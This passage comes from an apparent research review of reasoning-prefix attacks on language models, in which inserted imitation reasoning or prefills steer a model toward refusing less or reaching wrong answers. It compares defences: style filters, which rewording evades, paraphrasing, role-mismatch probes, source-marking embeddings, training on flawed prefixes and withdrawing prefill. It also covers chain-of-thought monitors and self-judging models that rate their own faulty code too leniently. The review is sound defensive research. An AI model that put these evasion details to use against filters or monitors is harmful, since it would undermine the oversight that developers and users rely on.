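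Another of their experiments avoids this problem by removing the source of the influence. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 questions where the hint had led the model to that answer. For each, they took a chain of thought that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, inserted the first part of the chain as a prefill, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and this rate usually didn't jump suddenly at any one sentence.

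The reasoning could therefore pass on the influence of a hint that was no longer in the model's input. The gradual rise differs from the refusals Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, where one opening sentence could determine the outcome. The rise suggests that an inserted passage can work by adding many small reasons for a conclusion, although the passage could also be adding more and more words associated with the answer.

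### Deleting a failed attempt or summarising it

A summary keeps some of a passage's content and removes most of its wording. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) used summaries to study failed branches, which are lines of reasoning that a model starts and then abandons. They took 80 chains of thought from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B that ended in wrong answers to math problems. They cut each chain after a failed branch, then kept the branch, deleted it, or replaced it with a short summary. The model continued eight times from each version. The table shows how often it reached the right answer.

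| Model and branch | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch helped in every case, so abandoned reasoning can still influence a model. The effect is probably smaller for failed branches in general, because the researchers used only chains that had ended in a wrong answer.

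For DeepSeek R1, summarizing the failed branch helped almost as much as deleting it. If the branch's ideas had caused the harm, the summary should have preserved more of it, so the branch's length or wording probably mattered more. Summarizing GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch gave only about a sixth of the benefit of deleting it, which is the opposite pattern. The result for that model's last failed branch was closer to DeepSeek R1's, so differences between the models can't fully explain the contrast.

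A summary also differs from the original in more than wording. It is shorter, may leave out the mistaken step that caused the problem, and may make it clearer that the attempt failed. Feng and colleagues did not compare it with a paraphrase of the same length, which would have tested wording more directly. The results still matter for reasoning-prefix attacks because they suggest a long passage can have an effect that a brief statement of its content does not.

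### Starting the turn again

The smallest change to the text is a token-level intervention, which adds, removes or replaces single tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* took a partly written harmful reply, inserted the special tokens that normally open the model's turn, and had the model continue from there.

After a prefill of 500 tokens from a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests. With the opening tokens inserted again, it refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill. With the tokens inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text.

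The tokens don't cause refusals by themselves. Inserting them into Gemma's answers to seven ordinary sets of questions triggered refusals in at most 0.6% of the answers. When Gemma refused in harmful conversations, it must therefore have been responding to the harmful content. The result also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models refused harmful requests much less often without the special tokens that follow the user's instruction.

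Restarting the turn worked less well in models with weaker refusal training, such as a distilled DeepSeek model, although a probe on the inserted tokens could still identify the harmful text almost every time.

If a few tokens with no content about the request can reverse the model's course, the model probably wasn't committed to that course. The simplest explanation is that it was continuing a text, and the new tokens removed the need to finish a sentence and returned the model to the start of a reply, where Qi and colleagues found that safety training has most of its effect.

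Still, this doesn't rule out semantic commitment, which as defined here has to survive rewording but not a restart. The prefills were also harmful answers rather than arguments for complying, so they contained little for the model to commit to. And models don't always drop an earlier position when they answer again. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B usually kept an earlier answer it could see, but the questions were about geography, where refusal training shouldn't affect the answers.

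A better test would insert reasoning that argues for a conclusion, then restart the model's turn by inserting its opening tokens. It would cover both requests that the model normally refuses and everyday choices, such as arguing for tea when the model normally picks coffee. It would also need a control that inserts a neutral token, such as a line break, in place of the opening tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that a line break gave a probe a weaker signal of harm than the opening tokens did, but did not report whether a line break would restore refusals. If the model still chose tea after a restart but refused the harmful request, the inserted conclusion would have survived, and refusal training would have overridden it only where the two conflicted. If the model refused and also went back to coffee, the inserted reasoning was probably influencing it only while it was continuing the same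 text.

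## What each explanation implies for filters and monitors

Inserting the tokens that open the model's turn can restore refusals partway through a reply. Most other defences act earlier, either by screening or changing the text before the model reads it or by changing the model itself. A defence that should work under one explanation of why reasoning-prefix attacks succeed may do nothing if another explanation is right.

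### Filters on surface features

A simple filter searches text from users, web pages and tools for the words and sentence patterns of a model's reasoning. Under the priming account, the filter should work well, because an attacker who removes those features also removes what made the passage effective. It should also work under role attribution if it detects the same style that the model does. Under semantic commitment it should fail, because an attacker can make the same argument in other words.

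Suppose a filter stops 95% of passages in the model's reasoning style and none of the reworded ones. Ye and colleagues found average success rates of 61% for styled passages and 10% for reworded ones. With the filter in place, the rates become:

styled: 0.61 × (1 − 0.95) ≈ 3%

reworded: 0.10 × (1 − 0) = 10%

An attacker who knows about the filter would reword the passage and succeed 10% of the time. The filter therefore cuts the attacker's best success rate from 61% to 10%, even though it never stops a reworded passage. If the attack worked only through meaning, reworded passages would still succeed 61% of the time, and the filter would be useless against rewording.

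Making the filter stricter helps only until it stops about 84% of styled passages (1 − 10/61). Beyond that, attackers do better by rewording, and their best success rate stays at 10%.

The calculation assumes that styled passages the filter misses are as effective as the ones it catches. The missed passages may be less effective, since they probably contain less of the style. The calculation also assumes that the averages hold for the model in question, that no partly reworded passage works better, and that the attacker tries once. With ten independent attempts at 10%, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests fail every time.

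The 10% figure also comes from user messages. Wang and colleagues tested everyday choices with passages placed in the model's own turn, and found that rewording a passage hardly changed how often models followed it. A style filter might therefore do little against prefills.

A filter would also flag harmless messages, because people have good reasons to send a model some reasoning. A developer might want help with an agent's log, for example. Suppose 100 of every million messages contain an attack, and the filter catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It would flag about 10,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. These rates are invented, but any filter for a rare attack has this problem.

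Some developers instead strip imitation role tags from incoming text, but Illendula, Livingston and colleagues found in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) that this defence is unreliable and its effect depends on the model.

### Paraphrasing text from outside

A provider could have a language model paraphrase every user message, web page and tool output before the main model reads it. This would produce no false alarms because it would not try to detect attacks. Priming predicts that paraphrasing weakens the attack. Role attribution predicts the same if the paraphrase no longer sounds like the main model's reasoning. That is a reason not to use a copy of the main model as the paraphraser. Semantic commitment predicts little benefit, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim.

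The closest measurement of the benefit is the drop Ye and colleagues found after rewording, but it is probably an overestimate, because their paraphraser was designed to remove the target model's style. A general paraphraser would run without information about which messages contained an attack, and might leave more of that style intact.

Paraphrasing would also damage every message whose exact wording matters, such as code, contracts or text for translation. Even careful paraphrases can lose content, as when expressions of doubt disappeared in the experiment by von Recum and colleagues. The paraphraser also has to process the untrusted text, so it needs protection too.

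### Classifiers that should judge meaning

If models commit to what a passage says, a classifier based on meaning is the natural defence. Role attribution predicts that its success will depend on which features it detects. A classifier that detects persuasive arguments would miss many attacks, because absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones in Ye and colleagues' experiments. A classifier applied to the user's request or the model's final answer could ignore the inserted passage, and should work for harmful requests under any of the explanations. It would not help when an attacker distorts an ordinary judgement, because the request and the answer can both look harmless.

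Classifiers may also learn something other than meaning. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested five filters that screen prompts for attacks. They used ordinary harmless prompts, 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override", and the same 113 prompts with those words removed. The table shows how often each filter wrongly flagged a prompt.

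| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack-related words | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because they use the same prompts. Removing a few words cut ProtectAIv2's false positive rate by 30 points, so that filter was responding to vocabulary. LakeraGuard's rate fell by only about 11 points and stayed far above its rate on ordinary prompts, so something else about those prompts must have triggered it.

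Li and colleagues cite 2024 versions of all five filters, and newer ones may be better. The filters also had to detect injected instructions rather than imitation reasoning. Still, the results show that a filter sold as detecting intent can behave like a word filter. It would then have the same weaknesses as a word filter, including missing reworded attacks if the semantic commitment explanation is right.

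### Comparing two roles

The software that runs a model assigns a role tag to each piece of text, so the assigned role is always available. Ye and colleagues left open whether providers could detect attacks by comparing that role with the one a probe predicts from the model's activations. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, built such a detector for text in tool outputs that imitates a user message.

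The detector uses a linear probe that predicts whether each token belongs to a tool output. The probe was trained on conversations without attacks, and it worked best when the messages in them were strings of random tokens, which left no meaning or style to learn from. The detector raises an alarm when the probe classifies part of a tool output as text from somewhere else.

Edelman and colleagues tested the detector on clean examples and on only those attacks that had worked on the model at least once in eight runs. They measured how many of these attacks it caught while wrongly flagging no more than 1% of the clean examples. The detector separated attacks from clean text almost perfectly. It outperformed both the best of over 100 versions of a probe modelled on Ye and colleagues' design and probes trained on real attacks.

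Another check was to ask the model who had sent each part of the conversation. The answers closely matched the model's behavior, but the questions required a lot of extra computation, and an attacker who knew about the check could interfere with it.

This is a very good result, but it concerns a different kind of impersonation. Imitation reasoning may be harder to detect, because Ye and colleagues could separate reasoning from the other roles in only some models. The doubts about whether role scores cause attacks to succeed matter less here, because a detector only needs a signal that reliably accompanies attacks, even if it doesn't cause their success.

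If the role-attribution explanation is right, a detector that compares a text's role tag with the role the model assigns to it targets the cause of the attack. If the semantic-commitment explanation is right, the detector will miss claims that the model accepts while correctly recognising that they came from someone else. It can't catch prefills under any explanation, because the software places them under the model's own tag and there is no mismatch when the model treats them as its own.

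Detectors that read activations can also be better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey compared five of these detectors on both kinds of attack. In Qwen3.6-35B, PIShield, a detector trained to recognise injected instructions, ranked failed attacks above harmless prompts 90% of the time, but successful ones only 64% of the time. A detector that measures where the model's attention goes showed the opposite pattern, with 69% for failed attacks and 95% for successful ones.

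Gupta and Tembey suggest that models can easily recognise and reject blatant attacks. If so, many of PIShield's alarms would be for attacks the model would have resisted anyway. However, they had strengthened some of the successful attacks, so differences in wording could explain part of the gap.

Recognising an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injected instruction. In 47.0% of those turns, Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

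### Marking the source of every token

Role tags mark only where a message begins and ends. Two methods mark every token instead, by changing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector for the token's source:

input = token embedding + source embedding

Text can come from the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, grouping the numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). The same word then has one representation as an instruction and another as data.

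Role attribution predicts a large benefit from marks that show where text came from, because the model would no longer have to infer the source from style. Semantic commitment predicts a benefit only if the model also learns to give less weight to outside claims. Priming predicts a smaller benefit than role attribution does, because the words and their order stay the same.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Rotating the data's embeddings lowered the average success rate of instructions hidden in text to 4.9%, compared with 14.7% for models that marked data only with special tokens and a written explanation. On a harder test, the success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. When the researchers left the hidden instructions' embeddings unrotated, the model followed them almost twice as often, which is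 good evidence that the rotation itself provides protection.

The evidence for added vectors is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary data resisted 66.35% of hidden instructions with the vectors and 50.60% with special tokens alone. Zverev and colleagues found that the same method barely changed average attack success, and that information about the source became harder to read in the model's later layers. Wu and colleagues also checked for unnecessary refusals by sending their models 691 harmless prompts. Compliance rose by about 10% with one set of training data and fell slightly with the other two.

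Neither group tested its method against imitation reasoning. ASIDE distinguishes only instructions from data, so it would treat imitation reasoning in a user's instructions like the rest of the message. Wu and colleagues' method gives the model's output its own mark, but the software would probably give a prefill that mark too unless it tracked which tokens the model had produced. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

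*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prevention can't be perfect in models that represent instructions and data the same way and don't enforce a separation between them. One reason is that training can cover only finitely many wordings of a given meaning. Marked embeddings address part of the problem, but the model's attention still mixes marked and unmarked text.

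### Training on flawed prefixes

Developers can also train a model to recover when a flawed opening gets into its reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first measured how much an opening matters. They inserted the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five DeepSeek distilled models into the other four. The share of safe replies to harmful requests fell by an average of 36.4% of its original value.

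An opening from the safest model raised the share in the other models by an average of 91.7%, but that average is misleading because the increases varied widely. The share rose from 14.01% to 51.12% in the least safe model and only from 67.75% to 69.33% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

They then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of prompts. In half of the safety examples, the model had to continue from flawed reasoning that favoured complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The model earned a high reward only if its final answer went against the inserted reasoning. Training changed only how the model continued, so it never learned to write the flawed openings itself. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

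| Training | Safe replies to harmful requests | Safe replies after inserted unsafe reasoning | Helpfulness on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.83% | 45.05% | 90.40% |
| Reinforcement learning without prefixes | 96.81% | 79.23% | 78.00% |
| Reinforcement learning with flawed prefixes | 99.68% | 98.70% | 91.87% |

Ordinary safety training made the model less helpful on harmless requests, but training with flawed prefixes did not. Peng and colleagues also inserted the flawed reasoning three times in a row, telling the model to start again each time. The model trained with flawed prefixes still replied safely 97.44% of the time, compared with 69.65% for the model trained without them.

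All three explanations predict some improvement. Under priming, the model learns that a reversal often follows such an opening. Under semantic commitment, it learns to check claims before acting on them. Under role attribution, it learns that text in its own turn may be wrong.

The best clue comes from varying which model wrote the training prefixes. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with flawed reasoning from either a DeepSeek distilled model or a small Llama model, and both versions gave safe replies after inserted reasoning 99.68% of the time. If the training had taught the model to distrust a particular wording or style, the two versions should have differed more. But every inserted opening pointed toward the wrong conclusion, so the model may have learned to go against anything that seems foreign. A test with sound inserted reasoning would help rule that out.

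Other training has produced much narrower rules. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5-27B to ignore misleading style and content, and another to ignore imitation role tags. Each copy did very well on new examples of what it was trained to ignore. The copy trained against imitation tags gained no protection against misleading content, while the other improved only slightly on a few kinds of imitation tag.

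Li and colleagues found that models trained to resist injected instructions seem to follow an even cruder rule, which is to refuse whatever comes later in the prompt. When a prompt contained two harmless general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%. The model apparently learned this rule because attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt.

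Training a model to distrust imitation reasoning may also make it distrust its own. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell the two apart has to distrust both. It must then spend effort checking genuine reasoning, and it may stop acting on its own sound conclusions.

Peng and colleagues' results show little sign that training with prefixes makes models waste effort. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.60% on a set of mathematics problems after this training, compared with 82.20% after training without prefixes, and the 14-billion-parameter model's responses were about as long overall under either kind of training. But accuracy and length are poor measures of whether a model's reasoning still predicts what it will do. For anyone who monitors that reasoning, losing this predictive value may be a more serious problem than wasted effort.

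### Withdrawing prefill

A provider can also block outsiders from writing in the model's turn. This defence removes prefills, so it doesn't depend on why they work. It doesn't stop imitation reasoning in a user message or a web page, and it can't protect open-weight models.

In 2025, Peng and colleagues wrote that commercial interfaces widely supported prefilled reasoning. At least some models, including Anthropic's recent ones, no longer support it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Attribution Bias* that interface limits prevented them from prefilling the current turn of reasoning models.

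Without prefills, developers lose a convenient way to control answer format, and outside researchers lose a way to test how a model recovers from bad reasoning. The security benefit depends on how many attackers would otherwise have used prefills rather than user messages, and success rates alone can't show that.

The table summarises what each explanation predicts.

| Defence | If priming is right | If semantic commitment is right | If role attribution is right | Closest evidence |
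|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on surface features | Helps | Fails once attackers reword | Helps if it recognises the style | Ye and colleagues: success fell from 61% to 10% after rewording |
| Paraphrase outside text | Helps | Little effect | Helps if the style goes | The same experiment, which did not test a working defence |
| Classifier for meaning | May miss effective wording | Helps | Helps if it judges the request or answer | Li and colleagues: some filters responded to single words |
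| Compare perceived and assigned roles | Helps only if role scores happen to track wording | Misses claims the model accepts from others | Helps, except with prefills | Edelman and colleagues: near-perfect for text posing as the user |
| Mark every token's source | Small effect | Helps if the model discounts outside claims | Helps | Zverev and colleagues: models followed fewer hidden instructions |
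| Train on flawed prefixes | Helps, mostly with familiar wording | Helps | Helps, but may weaken trust in genuine reasoning | Peng and colleagues: 98.70% safe replies after unsafe reasoning |
| Withdraw prefill | Stops prefills only | Stops prefills only | Stops prefills only | Some providers have restricted it, with no direct measure of the benefit |

### What a supplied opening does to a trace

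Some monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something harmful. If someone else wrote the opening, that part is not evidence of what the model was inclined to do. A likelihood ratio makes this precise:

evidence ratio = P(text | model inclined to cause harm) / P(text | model not inclined)

Inserted text appears with probability 1 whatever the model is like. The likelihood ratio between any two hypotheses about the model is therefore 1, so the text should not change anyone's opinion of the model.

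The model's continuation can still be evidence, but it is usually weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any insertion a harmful model writes an alarming plan 60% of the time and a harmless model does so 2% of the time. The harmful model is then 30 times as likely to write one. After an inserted opening that leads towards such a plan, the figures might be 80% and 60%, making the harmful model only about 1.3 times as likely to write one. A researcher who inserts alarming reasoning and then finds more of it has therefore learned little about the model's own inclinations.

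A monitor that only has to prevent harm can be less strict. If the trace contains a plan to delete a company's files, that is a reason to block the deletion, whoever started the plan.

Each explanation implies a different way to read the rest of the trace. Under priming, alarming words may only echo the opening, so the monitor should give more weight to what the model is about to do. Under semantic commitment, the continuation is good evidence of the model's next action, but not of what it would have done without the inserted prefix. Under role attribution, asking the model where a conclusion came from may not help, because it may sincerely report the inserted conclusion as its own, as DeepSeek-R1 may have done in the case study by Hao and colleagues.

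Giving the monitor a record of which tokens the model produced would help. Providers can keep such a record, but an outsider who sees only the finished text can't reconstruct it reliably. The record would not completely separate the influence of the inserted text from that of the model's own sentences, because those sentences may depend on the inserted text. Researchers can estimate that dependence by sampling many continuations with and without the inserted text and comparing how often the harmful action follows.

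### Models that judge their own turns

Developers sometimes have a model check its own work, such as code it has just written. Khullar and colleagues tested whether models judge the same action more leniently when it appears in their own turn. In the baseline, the model judged an action shown in a user message in a new conversation. In the other two arrangements, it judged the action in the same response that produced it or in its next turn.

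The ten models tested showed this bias in many settings, but not all. When GPT-5 both wrote and judged code, its baseline ratings placed a working solution above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it judged the code in the next turn, and to 89% when it did so in the same response, mainly because it rated faulty code too highly. In a different setting, the bias made monitors five times more likely to approve code that had followed an injected instruction. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce the bias.

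Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. In the baseline arrangement, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named that model, another model or no author. The bias was strongest when the text was in the model's own turn and the model really had written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code as if the code were its own, its rankings were still right 99% of the time.

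This pattern fits role attribution if models identify their own text by its position and style rather than by a label. It also fits commitment, because a model that has just chosen a solution may continue to support it. The experiments can't separate these explanations because a model's own code reflects both its style and its decisions.

In a reasoning-prefix attack, the attacker writes the opening of the trace and the model writes the rest. Khullar and colleagues did not test these attacks, but their results suggest that a model checking such a trace would be more lenient about its own continuation than about the inserted opening. That would be a serious weakness, because the model turns the opening into an answer or an action in the continuation.

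Moving the trace and the proposed action to a new conversation and asking for a judgement there avoids most of the problem. This takes more compute, because the model has to process the text again. Developers also need to test monitors on text that the monitoring model wrote itself. On a test that used only inserted examples, the weaker arrangements would have scored the same 99% as the baseline.
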